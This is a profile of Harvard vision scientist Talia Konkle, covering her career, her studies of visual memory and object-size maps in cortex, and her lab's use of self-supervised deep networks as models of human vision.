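# Talia Konkle: from vision science at MIT to Harvard and the Kempner Institute

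## Education, appointments and field of research

Talia Konkle is a vision scientist and Professor of Psychology at Harvard University. She directs the Mind Brain Behavior Interfaculty Initiative, which connects people who study the mind and brain across Harvard's schools. She also belongs to two Harvard research centers, the Center for Brain Science and the Kempner Institute, which studies intelligence in both brains and machines. Konkle describes her main research question as how patterns of light become meaningful representations of the objects, agents and environments around us. She has studied this with behavioral experiments, brain scans and, more recently, artificial neural networks.

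### Vision as a problem, and the tools for studying it

Seeing is hard, though it feels effortless. In an interview for *What Computer Vision Models Reveal About Human Brains* (McDonough, 2024), Konkle called vision a computational problem. The input is a pattern of light on the receptors at the back of the eye, and the output is an identification from a vast number of possibilities. The eye's measurements are sparse and imprecise, and the brain fills in much of the color and detail that we seem to see. The pattern a coffee cup casts on the eye also changes with angle, distance and lighting, so the brain cannot identify the cup by matching the light to a single stored pattern.

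The brain recognizes what it sees mostly in the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas along its underside. Early areas respond to simple local features, such as an edge at a particular angle. Later ones respond to larger and more complex parts of the image, and eventually to whole objects. A third of human cortex is devoted to seeing, according to *Towards a computationally precise characterization of the human ventral visual pathway*, the abstract on NIH RePORTER of another researcher's grant from the US National Institutes of Health.

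Konkle works mainly on the late stages of visual processing. Some patches of cortex there, called category-selective regions, respond strongly to faces, others to bodies or to written words, and much less to anything else. The brain has no room for a separate detector for every possible thing, and in much of her research Konkle investigates how the rest of this cortex processes objects such as chairs, keys and teapots.

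Her main method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which maps brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, fresh blood flows in, and oxygen-rich blood has slightly different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood. The scanner records this difference in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each of which contains a great many neurons. A volunteer looks at pictures in the scanner, and the experimenter gets one number per voxel for each picture. The signal lags neural activity by several seconds and averages over the neurons in each voxel. Scanning is also slow, and according to the same NIH RePORTER abstract, the difficulty of testing large numbers of images is a key barrier to a precise account of the ventral stream.

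Together, those numbers are an example of a representation, which is the pattern of activity that an image produces in a brain area or a network layer. With 1,000 voxels, each picture is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the distance between two points measures how differently the area responds to the two pictures. If pictures of dogs are close together and far from pictures of shoes, the area carries information that distinguishes dogs from shoes, even if no single voxel does so reliably.

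Artificial networks can be compared with brains because they also produce representations. A deep network consists of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and f is the function. The first layer takes in the pixels of an image, and each later layer takes in the output of earlier ones. The weights usually start out random. During training, a procedure repeatedly measures how far the network's output is from the goal and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, using a very large number of images.

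Early computer vision models were trained to assign each photograph to one of a thousand categories, using photographs that people had already labeled. Self-supervised learning needs no labels. In the version Konkle described to McDonough, the network learns only to tell each picture apart from the others, yet pictures of cheetahs still end up near one another in its representation, as do pictures of shoes. This bears on an old dispute about whether people are born with categories or can learn them from what they see. A network that forms categories without being given them proves that such learning is possible, but not that infants learn that way.

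Engineers built these models to identify things in photographs, not to predict brain activity. Around the mid-2010s, vision scientists began comparing the models with the brain and found that responses inside the networks could predict responses in the brain. NIH RePORTER's *Computational Models of the Ventral Visual Pathway in Humans*, another grant abstract, explains that this mattered because the field had, for the first time, precise models of recognition that could take an actual image as input. Konkle's position was typical in that she had mapped how different objects activate the cortex and had theories about why, but had no working model rich enough to test them.

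Konkle told McDonough that one could make "a solid case that the models are nothing like brains", since the biological system is many orders of magnitude more complex. The similarities appear at a coarser level, in how the two process information from stage to stage. Networks are useful because an experimenter can read out every unit's response to any image, or switch off chosen units and see what the model can no longer do. Comparable measurements in a living brain are slow and often impossible. Konkle now describes deep networks as "model organisms", the term biologists use for fruit flies and mice. But networks, unlike mice, share no ancestry with people, so each claimed resemblance needs its own evidence.

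### Berkeley and MIT

Konkle's *Curriculum Vitae* lists two bachelor's degrees from the University of California, Berkeley, one in applied mathematics with computer science and the other in cognitive science. She studied there from 2000 to 2004, with Richard Ivry as her adviser. That connection led to two papers, in 2006 and 2007, on movement rather than vision. One examined the variability of movements after magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex, and the other was a case report on mirror movements, in which one hand involuntarily copies the other. T. D. Verstynen was first author of both.

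Konkle was a doctoral student in Brain and Cognitive Sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2005 to 2011, advised by Aude Oliva. In her thesis, *The Role of Real-World Size in Object Representation*, Konkle (2011) argued that an object's physical size is a basic part of how the mind and brain represent it, because size affects how people use objects. For example, people pick up coins with their fingers, sit on chairs and steer by buildings. During her doctorate she also worked with Oliva, Timothy Brady and George Alvarez on how much detail people remember about what they see. Alvarez, who did his postdoctoral work at MIT, had already published with Konkle and Oliva in 2007 on visual search in moving displays.

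Konkle also studied the sense of touch as a side project. Christopher Moore, a neuroscientist at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, wanted to know whether the skin is subject to the kinds of illusion that vision scientists had long used to study the eye. The first result, in 2008, was a touch version of perceptual rivalry, which MIT News described as a change in what a person perceives while the stimulus stays the same. Olivia Carter was the paper's first author and Konkle its second.

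Konkle led the follow-up, in which she, Qi Wang, Vincent Hayward and Moore tested whether the motion aftereffect could cross from one sense to another. In this illusion, someone who stares at a waterfall for a while and then looks at the rocks beside it sees the rocks drift upward. MIT News' *How you feel the world impacts how you see it* describes an apparatus with a screen and, directly behind it, a one-centimeter square of 60 vibrating pins on which the volunteer rested a fingertip. Horizontal stripes moved up or down the screen for ten seconds and vanished. Then a single row of pins vibrated in place, all at once, and all eight volunteers felt the row sweep across the finger in the direction opposite to the stripes. Touch also affected vision. After rows of pins had vibrated one after another for ten seconds, which felt like something sliding along the fingertip, motionless stripes on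 the screen appeared to drift the other way.

Moore took this as a sign that touch and vision use overlapping circuits to process motion. The study had only eight participants, and an illusion alone cannot show where in the brain the overlap lies. Moore's team planned to look next at MT, a motion area of the visual cortex. Konkle used the result to correct the common belief that aftereffects come from tired neurons: "Our neurons are not tired, they are constantly adapting to the world around us." In 2010 she was also second author, after Marina Bedny, of a paper on a sensitive period in the development of MT and a neighboring area. Her entry in Neurotree, an online academic family tree, lists both Moore and Oliva as mentors from her MIT years.

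Konkle was thinking about machine vision before she worked with deep networks. In 2012, when she and Oliva published their brain-imaging work on object size, they told MIT News that studying how active observers move through the world "also matters for making machines that can see like us".

### Trento and Harvard

Konkle spent the year after her doctorate, 2011 to 2012, at the Center for Mind/Brain Sciences of the University of Trento in Italy, and the next three years as a postdoctoral fellow in Harvard's Department of Psychology. Alfonso Caramazza, a Harvard psychologist with ties to Trento, supervised her. Harvard's Cognitive Neuropsychology Laboratory lists her as a former member (*Talia Konkle*). With Caramazza, she extended the work on object size by adding a second distinction, between animals and inanimate things.

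Harvard appointed her assistant professor in July 2015. Her first doctoral students included Bria Long, Emilie Josephs and Leyla Tarhan. She taught a course on fMRI methods every year from 2018 to 2021. Jacob Prince, a co-author on much of the later work with deep networks, was a research assistant in the lab in 2018 and 2019 and returned as a graduate student in 2021. Konkle became a tenured full professor on January 1, 2023, according to the Harvard Department of Psychology's *Talia Konkle*.

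Later that year she took over the Mind Brain Behavior Initiative (MBB) from Caramazza, her former supervisor, who had led it for 14 years, according to MBB's *Konkle appointed director of Mind Brain Behavior Interfaculty Initiative*. Harvard announced the appointment on September 13, 2023, according to MBB's *News*, and she started that fall term.

MBB dates from 1993, when Harvard's president, Neil Rudenstine, wanted to bring together faculty from schools that had little to do with one another. It reports to the Provost's Office, the university's central academic administration, and much of its work is funding and organizing projects that no single department would take on. The Harvard Mind Brain Behavior Initiative's *About* lists research awards for collaborating faculty, for postdoctoral fellows whose projects cross disciplines and for students, along with travel awards and money for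 community events. One current fellow, with advisers in engineering and medicine, is exploring whether reconstructive surgery can create new neural pathways for controlling assistive devices.

The initiative also has a large teaching side. Undergraduates can follow an MBB track within seven fields, which The Harvard Crimson listed in 2018 as psychology, neurobiology, philosophy, linguistics, computer science, human evolutionary biology and history of science. Under Caramazza, the initiative had added a postdoctoral program and a summer school in Trento. When Konkle was appointed, she spoke of "real interdisciplinary convergence to understand intelligence and human behavior". She remains in the post, and the Harvard Mind Brain Behavior Initiative's *Talia Konkle* lists her as faculty director and a steering committee member.

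### The joint laboratory with George Alvarez

Konkle runs her research group jointly with Alvarez, also a Professor of Psychology at Harvard. Their labs together form the Harvard Vision Sciences Lab, with one combined group in a shared space. The two researchers were collaborating long before they began working on deep networks. By early 2022 they had 14 papers together in print or in press, most of them on memory, attention and visual search.

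Konkle and Alvarez became interested in deep networks for different reasons. Alvarez writes in *George Alvarez* that his early research measured the limits on how much people can attend to, track and remember. Explaining those limits often seemed to require knowing the format in which the brain stores visual information, and the field had no good models beyond the early stages of vision. The rapid advance of machine vision after 2012 supplied candidate models. Konkle came with maps of the cortex and wanted to know why they look as they do. The joint lab now uses methods from machine vision to build models of human vision, and experiments from human vision science to examine what goes on inside the networks. Konkle's part of the program also includes brain imaging and collaborations with neurophysiologists, who can measure neural responses in finer detail than a scanner can.

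### Awards and grants

The Vision Sciences Society gave Konkle its Young Investigator Award in 2019, which honors researchers who have made a significant contribution early in their careers. The society's *2019 Young Investigator* (2019) highlights two lines of work that began at MIT. One found that the processing of objects depends on their real-world size, and the other found that detailed visual memory depends more on what people know about objects than on how the objects look.

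In 2023 she became the first recipient of the Lila R. Gleitman Prize, named for a psychologist who studied how children acquire language. The prize goes to an early-career woman in cognitive science and, according to the Cognitive Science Society's *Lila R. Gleitman Prize*, comes with $35,000 and an invitation to speak at the society's annual meeting. According to the citation in Underline's *Talia Konkle*, she was recognized for a decade of research on how the visual system computes representations of objects and for sharing research tools openly. Her earlier, smaller honors include a new investigator award from the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* in 2013 and two teaching prizes she won as a student at MIT.

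Her longest listed project grant is a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a five-year grant for early-career faculty. It ran from 2020 to 2025 under the title "The Tuning and Topography of the Ventral Visual Stream". Tuning means what a piece of cortex responds to, and topography means where on the cortical surface that piece lies. The title joins the two because of a premise that the Konkle Lab set out on its website at about that time. The lab held that strong biological constraints shape the brain's connections, so where a kind of information turns up is not arbitrary and offers a clue to what the system is for. Papers that NSF files under award 1942438, which appears to be this grant, show how far the work had moved toward artificial neural networks. One compares the human ventral stream with a network trained without category labels, and another is about how a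 network joins separate edges into a continuous contour.

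## Early findings on visual memory and object size

Konkle's doctoral research with Oliva covered visual memory and object size. Konkle and Oliva proposed that the cortex's responses to everyday objects are organized by the objects' real-world size rather than the size of their pictures. Later experiments have mostly supported the memory findings, but the claim about size has needed more revision, much of it by Konkle and her collaborators.

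### Memory for thousands of objects

Psychologists already knew that people can recognize thousands of pictures. In 1973 Lionel Standing reported that people who had seen 10,000 pictures could later pick the familiar one out of a pair 83% of the time. But the two pictures in a pair were usually very different, so someone who remembered only that a picture showed a wedding could tell it from a picture of a beach. Many researchers therefore assumed that people store the gist of a picture and little else.

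In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) tested that assumption with harder pairs. They showed 14 adults 2,500 objects, each of a different kind, for three seconds each over five and a half hours. The participants then saw 300 pairs of pictures and chose the picture in each pair that they had seen before. Guessing would have given 50% correct.

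| The other picture in the pair | What a person had to remember | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| An object of a new kind | What kind of object it was | 92.5% |
| A different object of the same kind | Which one it was | 87.6% |
| The same object in another state or pose | How it looked at the time | 87.2% |

The last two rows are evidence that participants remembered details. Someone who remembers only "a teacup" cannot choose between two teacups, and someone who remembers which door it was may still not know whether it was open. Participants did not know which objects would be tested or what the alternatives would be, so they could not prepare by memorizing one useful feature. To do this well, they must have stored many details of most objects.

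Brady and colleagues also used these results to estimate the capacity of memory, with a model by Thomas Landauer. The model assumes that memory stores each picture as a random code b bits long. A person has to guess only when the new picture has the same code as one of the n pictures in memory, and half of those guesses are wrong. If p is the proportion of correct choices, then b = −log₂[1 − (2p − 1)^(1/n)]. With 2,500 pictures and 92% correct, b is 13.8 bits, which allows about 14,000 different codes. Telling apart two objects of the same kind takes two more bits. Two bits give four codes, so the objects share a code a quarter of the time, and people guess wrong in half of those cases, which leaves 87.5% correct. Another two bits for the object's state bring the total to 17.8 bits, or about 228,000 codes.

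That is sixteen times the first figure, but the result depends on the test. A fourth type of pair would have added more bits, and the sum is valid only if people use different information to recognize an object and its state. Brady and colleagues offered the figure as a lower bound and said it does not describe the code the brain uses. They also warned against calling this memory photographic. The participants were trying to remember details, whereas in everyday life people often miss large changes in front of them.

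All four researchers designed the study, ran it and wrote it up. Brady was the first author, and MIT News named Oliva as the senior author. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* (2017) extended the result to children, who have had far less practice at telling similar objects apart.

### What protects a memory

Every object in the 2008 experiment was of a different kind, so the memories may have interfered little with one another. In a follow-up led by Konkle, *Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects* (2010), she, Brady and colleagues showed 18 people 2,800 pictures, with one to sixteen examples of each kind of object. They then tested whether people could tell the first example from a new one. People were right 89% of the time when they had seen one backpack, for example, and 82% when they had seen sixteen. Accuracy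 fell by about two percentage points each time the number of examples doubled.

This small drop came from only fifteen extra pictures. In Standing's experiments, accuracy fell about as much, from 91% to 83%, when the number of pictures rose from 2,500 to 10,000. Similar things evidently interfere with one another far more than unrelated things do.

To find out which kinds of similarity interfere with memory, Konkle and colleagues had other volunteers rate 200 categories on how much their members varied in color, how much they varied in shape, and how many different kinds they included. Coffee mugs, for example, vary greatly in color but come in few kinds, while cars come in many. Interference was lower for categories with more kinds (a correlation of 0.15). Variety of color and shape made no measurable difference (correlations of −0.02 and 0.04).

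To check whether the color and shape ratings were sound, the researchers had six people search for a particular object among others of its category. People found the target faster when the colors varied more (a correlation of −0.67 with search time), and the number of kinds had no effect. So the color ratings measured something that matters for vision, even though it did not help memory. The check is much less convincing for shape, which had only a weak effect on search.

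The positive finding is also modest, since Konkle and colleagues calculated that the number of kinds accounts for about 13% of the variation in interference that could be explained given the noise in their measurements. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* (2012) gives visual similarity a larger role, at least for natural images. Other work also supports the view that knowledge matters. Roy Shoval, Nurit Gronau and Tal Makovski asked whether the large capacity is visual or depends on what the objects mean. They concluded that it depends on meaning, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful*.

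### Big and small objects in the cortex

By 2012 researchers knew of brain regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes and words. But most other things, such as shoes and cars, activate a broad stretch of cortex, and they did not know whether these responses had any large-scale order.

For *A Real-World Size Organization of Object Responses in Occipitotemporal Cortex*, Konkle and Oliva (2012) scanned 12 people with fMRI while they looked at pictures of 200 big objects, such as cars and pianos, and 200 small ones, such as strawberries and safety pins, all shown at the same size on the screen. On the underside of the brain, cortex near the midline responded more to big objects, and cortex farther out responded more to small ones. The same arrangement appeared in mirror image on the outer side of the brain.

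One region, in the parahippocampal cortex near the midline, responded more strongly to big objects in 10 of the 12 people. Two regions farther out responded more strongly to small objects, one in 9 people and the other in all 12. In eight new volunteers, these three regions responded 1.5 to 1.7 times as strongly to objects of their preferred size. But both big and small objects activated most of the cortex in question, so the map shows only differences in response strength.

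The next experiment separated real-world size from picture size. Eight people saw big and small objects in both large and small pictures, and all three regions kept their preferences. Early visual cortex responded more to large pictures, whatever they showed. The parahippocampal region also responded somewhat more to large pictures.

Konkle and Oliva then asked whether the regions respond to how big a person thinks an object is. Eight volunteers closed their eyes, listened to the names of objects and imagined them, sometimes at the wrong size, such as a "tiny piano" no bigger than a matchbox or a "giant peach" as big as a car. The regions' preferences did not switch, as they should have if imagined size determined them. In the left hemisphere, the small-object regions still responded more to the giant peach than to the tiny piano. The big-object region's preference for pianos weakened and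 was no longer statistically reliable, possibly because people picture a giant peach as filling more of their view. Konkle and Oliva concluded that these regions respond to something about objects that normally goes along with size, rather than to size in the abstract.

A later experiment reproduced only part of the map. *View Normalization of Object Size in the Right Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports stronger responses to big familiar objects in visual areas, but no distinct regions devoted to them. Objects in that experiment appeared at different places on the screen, which may have made the result less clear.

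### Animals, big objects and small objects

Konkle and Oliva had left animals out of their work on object size, but Konkle included them when she worked with Caramazza. Earlier studies had shown that the difference between responses to animals and to inanimate objects runs from the midline outward, in the same direction as size. This was puzzling because, if the brain treated the two distinctions as independent, one would expect them to run at right angles across the cortex.

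In *Tripartite Organization of the Ventral Stream by Animacy and Object Size* (2013), Konkle and Caramazza showed 15 people 240 pictures of big and small animals and objects. The small animals and objects were ones a person could hold in one or two hands, and the big objects were at least the size of a chair. The researchers then measured responses along a curved path that starts near the midline on the underside of the brain, goes around the outer side and returns toward the midline higher up.

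Big and small animals produced almost identical responses along this path (a correlation of 0.98). Responses to big and small objects differed more (0.89), and the difference between the two correlations was statistically reliable. The cortex therefore had three types of zone rather than four, in the order big objects, animals, small objects, animals, big objects. The known category-selective regions lined up with these zones. On average, 97% of the voxels in the face regions lay in the animal zones, and 94% of those in the scene regions lay in the big-object zones.

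Konkle and Caramazza gave two possible reasons why size would matter for objects but not for animals. One is that size affects how people use an object, as Konkle had argued in her thesis, but not what they need to know about an animal. A small animal can be dangerous, and people work out an animal's intentions in much the same way whatever its size. The zones might then differ because they connect to different brain networks, for reaching, finding one's way or understanding others. The other reason is that big objects may tend to have boxy shapes and small ones rounded shapes, while big and small animals have similar arrangements of parts. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and they may both be right, because an object's shape is usually related to its use.

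### What "size" stands for

Konkle and Oliva suggested in 2012 that the size map results from a combination of objects' shape, their use, and where their images fall on the retina. A car at a typical viewing distance takes up about 30 degrees of a person's view and a raisin at arm's length about one, so big objects extend further into peripheral vision. Later experiments tried to separate the effects of these three factors.

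Konkle's student Bria Long worked on the appearance of objects. Long, Konkle, Cohen and Alvarez (2016) studied "mid-level" features, bits of texture and shape that are more complex than contrast but simpler than a recognizable part of an object. Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, used an algorithm to turn pictures of animals and objects into "texforms", which keep some of the original's texture and rough shape but don't let people tell what is depicted. Texforms still evoked the large-scale layout by animacy and size along the entire ventral stream. Measures of curvature and the middle layers of a deep network both predicted the brain's responses to texforms well.

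The layout therefore does not depend on recognizing the object. The map remains, but much of the "size" in it may reflect how big and small things tend to look. Texforms do keep some category information, however. Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, point out that people can still sort them into animals and objects, or big and small things. Appearance also may not explain everything. Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen, in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, matched animate and inanimate objects closely for shape and still found regions that favored one or the other. Their result concerns animacy, though, so it does not show whether the same is true of size.

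In 2021 Magri, Konkle and Caramazza studied how the use of objects relates to the size map. They chose 72 kinds of object so that size was unrelated to how strongly an object makes people think of moving their bodies. The set included big objects that do so, such as swing sets, and small objects that do not, such as picture frames. In scans of 18 people, the size map appeared both among objects that people associate with action and among those that they do not. Comparing objects by action also produced a map, which looked much like the size map. The clearest and most repeatable maps came from comparing small objects that people handle with big objects that they do not, which are the usual combinations.

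An exploratory analysis then divided action into manipulability, or how much people use their hands on an object, and stability, or how firmly it stays in place. Manipulability was related to responses in the small-object region, mainly for small objects, and stability to responses in the big-object region, mainly for big ones. Vehicles such as bikes and scooters produced some of the weakest responses in the big-object region. Size was still one influence on the responses, but it cannot explain them by itself. The researchers chose some of the ratings after seeing the brain data, so this split still needs an independent test.

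Distance is another possible confound. Ran, Lu and Golomb (2024) noted in *Object size and depth representations in human visual cortex* that the pictures in earlier studies did not separate an object's real-world size from its distance from the viewer.

*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) reports a weak distinction between big and small objects at two months (a correlation of 0.09). The correlation rises to 0.30 at nine months, close to the adult value of 0.26. A two-month-old cannot pick up a cup or sit on a chair, so the earliest trace of the map cannot come from using objects, though use could still strengthen it later.

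The broadest test so far is by Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*. They analyzed the responses of three people to 8,640 natural photographs of 720 kinds of object, a far more varied set than the cut-out pictures used in earlier studies. They replicated the animacy map but only partly replicated the size map, which broke into more pieces than before, including an unexpected small-object zone between the main face and scene regions. The results also did not fit the three-part layout, because big animals produced stronger responses than small ones in face and body regions, and the zone once assigned to small objects responded most strongly to small animals.

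Stoinski and colleagues also compared size and animacy with 13 other properties, such as heaviness, naturalness and whether a thing can move. All 15 produced smooth maps, so a smooth map is weak evidence that the brain is organized by that property. They then measured how much each property improved the prediction of brain responses, averaging over every possible combination of the other 14. No property was the best predictor in every region. The ability to move did better than animacy in the main face and body regions, and the ability to be moved did slightly better than size in the scene regions. Size and heaviness did slightly better than the other properties in the previously reported small-object zone.

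The data came from only three people, although each was scanned at length. The results still differed from those of 2013 when Stoinski and colleagues used only the kinds of object from the original studies. They could not explain the differences and called for a direct replication of the original size experiments.

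## Deep networks as models of human vision

Konkle could see from brain scans which objects activate which parts of the cortex, but not what kind of learning would produce this organization. Researchers can choose how a deep network learns and which images it receives, then check whether anything like the brain's organization appears.

Konkle told McDonough that when deep networks arrived, her lab "immediately" began testing them with the experiments it had run on people. The change appears in published work from the late 2010s. In their 2018 study of texforms, Long, Yu and Konkle used the layers of an existing network to predict brain responses. A year later, according to Jacob Prince's curriculum vitae, he and Konkle presented a comparison of category-selective regions in brains and networks at the Vision Sciences Society's meeting. By 2020 Konkle and Alvarez were training networks with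 their own method.

### Learning without labels

Konkle and Alvarez called their method instance-prototype contrastive learning (IPCL). They described it in preprints in 2020 and 2021 and in *Nature Communications* in 2022. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to different views of one image, and different representations to other images. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, summarize how IPCL does this:

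1. The program makes five altered views of a photograph, for example by cropping it differently or changing its colors.
2. The network turns each view into a list of 128 numbers, scaled so that the list has length one. Each view is then a point on the surface of a 128-dimensional sphere.
3. The program averages the five points to get a prototype, z̄ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅)/5.
4. Training adjusts the weights to move the five points closer to their prototype and farther from the points of recently seen images, which the program keeps in a store.

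The store is essential because, if training only pulled views together, the network could reach the goal by mapping every image to the same point.

Training pushes each photograph away from all the others, even when two show cheetahs. Photographs of cheetahs still cluster because similar-looking pictures activate many of the same units in the network, which makes them hard to separate. Teaching the network the word "cheetah" afterward is then "a little lightweight operation", Konkle told McDonough.

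Konkle also said that the parallels with human brains are "just as strong" in these networks as in networks trained with labels. The lab's larger comparisons are consistent with this. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (2021) tested how well 72 networks predicted fMRI responses in 16 visual regions and found that both label-trained and self-supervised networks did relatively well.

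Konkle calls this "a learnability argument" against the view that categories must be innate. But the network's design and training images both helped it learn categories. Its layers imitate the visual system, and the images, though used without labels, came from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs that people had gathered to illustrate a thousand categories.

A more realistic test would train a network on what a child sees. Konkle mentioned a model from Brenden Lake's group at New York University that learned to categorize objects from video recorded by a camera on a young child's head. That model also received the words the child heard, so it did not learn from vision alone. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, a study that used the IPCL network as one of its models, found categories in the brain at two months, which limits the time available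 for learning them. Two months of looking may be enough, but the networks cannot show whether it is, because their training is so unlike an infant's experience.

### Face, scene, body and word units

Prince led the lab's most detailed study of categories in a network. He studied cognitive science at Yale. Between his two periods in Konkle's lab, he spent two years with the vision scientist Michael Tarr at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked on GLMsingle, a tool for estimating the brain's response to a single picture more accurately. Konkle and Alvarez jointly advise his doctorate, and the Harvard Department of Psychology's page *Jacob Prince* still listed him as a PhD student in mid-2026.

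The study addressed an old disagreement about category-selective regions. On the modular view, the face region and the scene region are separate devices, each specialized for its own category. On the distributed view, the brain represents every category by a pattern of activity across all of high-level visual cortex, and low responses matter as much as high ones. Brain damage that impairs only face recognition supports the modular view. But researchers can tell whether a person is viewing shoes or chairs from activity in the face region alone, which supports the distributed view.

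Prince and colleagues trained AlexNet, a network design from 2012, on ImageNet without labels, using a method called Barlow Twins. The method passes two altered copies of each photograph through the network. Across a batch of photographs, it calculates the correlation Cᵢⱼ between output i for the first copies and output j for the second. Training pushes every Cᵢᵢ toward 1, so that an output stays the same when the picture is altered, and every other Cᵢⱼ toward 0, so that different outputs carry different information. Some researchers don't consider this contrastive learning, because it never directly pushes images apart, but Prince and colleagues argue that it has the same effect. When they repeated the search for selective units in an IPCL network, they found all four kinds, though fewer for bodies.

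They found the units with the procedure that fMRI researchers use to locate category-selective regions. They showed the network 288 gray pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, plus 144 scrambled images. A unit counted as a face unit only if it responded reliably more to faces than to each of the other groups. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, and they stayed selective when tested with a second set of pictures, which were in color. In an untrained network with random weights, 14.6% of units in the same layer were selective, but their selectivity was weaker and did not carry over to the new pictures.

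The next experiment tested whether the network depends on these units. Prince and colleagues first trained a simple readout to name the ImageNet categories from the network's output, without changing the network. The correct name was among the readout's top five predictions 61.5% of the time. When they switched off all the face units, accuracy fell by 53 percentage points on the ten categories where it fell most. Switching off the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the categories with one set of images and measured the changes in accuracy with another, so chance alone cannot account for the difference.

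ImageNet has no category for faces, and switching off the network's face units mainly impaired recognition of dog breeds and things photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Switching off body units impaired recognition of animals and clothing. Switching off scene units affected places and large objects, which fits the overlap between scene regions and big-object cortex in Konkle's maps. Without word units, the network had trouble with padlocks and wallets, but also with insects. There is some evidence that a word region in the brain responds more to insects than to chairs or cars, though the network's trouble with insects may only reflect how little text ImageNet contains.

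In general, the more strongly a category activated a group of units, the more accuracy on that category fell when the researchers switched those units off (the average correlation between activity and change in accuracy was −0.57). This relationship disappeared when they switched off the same number of units at random. A label such as "face unit" therefore describes what activates a unit most, but the unit also helps the network recognize other things that activate it.

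### Predicting the brain from matching units

Prince and colleagues then used the units to predict activity in 11 category-selective brain regions in eight people, using the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI scans. The usual method predicts each voxel from a weighted sum of all the units in a layer, with any weights that fit. This can be misleading because scene units tend to respond weakly to faces, so giving them negative weights produces something that looks like a face response.

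The researchers therefore allowed only positive weights, pushed most of them to zero, and predicted each region's responses only from units with the same preference. They fitted the weights on 1,000 photographs and tested the predictions on 515 others. Predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.69 in the main scene region, 0.58 in a face region, 0.48 in a body region and 0.28 in a word region. The predictions also captured much of the pattern of similarities among photographs, including in the word region, where predicted and actual similarities correlated at 0.41.

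A network trained to recognize 3,372 individual people did worse at predicting responses in the same face region, with a correlation of 0.32. This is some evidence against the idea that the region exists to tell faces apart. But the test used photographs of varied natural scenes rather than many different faces, so it could not establish which network better explains how the region distinguishes one person from another. Prince and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence on both sides. Networks trained only to categorize objects are poor at telling individuals apart. But Vinken, Prince, Konkle and Livingstone found in 2023 that networks trained on ImageNet predicted the responses of monkeys' face neurons better than face-trained networks did, using 447 pictures of faces and 932 of other things.

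Prince and colleagues propose a middle position called contrastive coding. All the units belong to one system that learns to tell images apart, so what one unit responds to depends on what the others respond to. As a result, information about many categories is found throughout the system, but recognizing any one category depends on a small subset of units. The readout supports this last part of the proposal, since 85% of its connections ended up close to zero while accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

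The paper's title overstates the evidence by saying that contrastive learning "explains" category-selective regions, since a network trained with labels also developed selective units and predicted brain responses well. Prince and colleagues reasonably reply that learning a thousand labels also forces a network to make fine distinctions. But then the results support the broad idea that telling varied images apart is enough, rather than any particular learning method. Konkle's NSF grant covered both tuning and topography, but the study addresses only tuning. Units in the network's late layers have no physical location, so the model cannot explain why the brain's face-selective neurons cluster in patches.

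### When better vision models match the brain less well

In 2013 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognize objects respond to images much as neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex do, a late stage of the ventral visual stream. At the time, more accurate networks also matched the brain better, and many researchers hoped that engineers would keep producing better models of the brain as a by-product of improving accuracy.

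Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that gains in accuracy no longer make networks better models of biological vision. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models, the match to inferotemporal neurons improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks have since matched the neurons less well.

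A second test compared hundreds of networks from a standard library with recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural photographs. Of these networks, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. The third test compared which parts of a picture people and networks rely on. Volunteers marked the parts that helped them recognize an object, and here too the match got worse once networks passed a certain level of accuracy. The newer networks often relied on backgrounds, or even on watermarks.

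The 2024 study by Prince and colleagues used an old network design that is far less accurate than the networks at the turning point, so this objection does not overturn it. The objection counts more against the assumption that Konkle's lab can keep improving its models by adopting whatever engineers build next.

It is less clear that the match always gets worse. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, found that more accurate networks match the brain better, but the most accurate ones level off at similar scores. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained many versions of one of Meta's vision models and found that matching later brain areas took much more training, so more training can evidently help in some cases. These findings don't restore the earlier hope, because even a plateau would mean that greater accuracy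 no longer brings better brain models.

Konkle's lab compared 224 networks in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024), using groups that differed in one property at a time. Networks with very different designs predicted human brain activity about equally well, as did networks trained on images alone and networks trained on images with text. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

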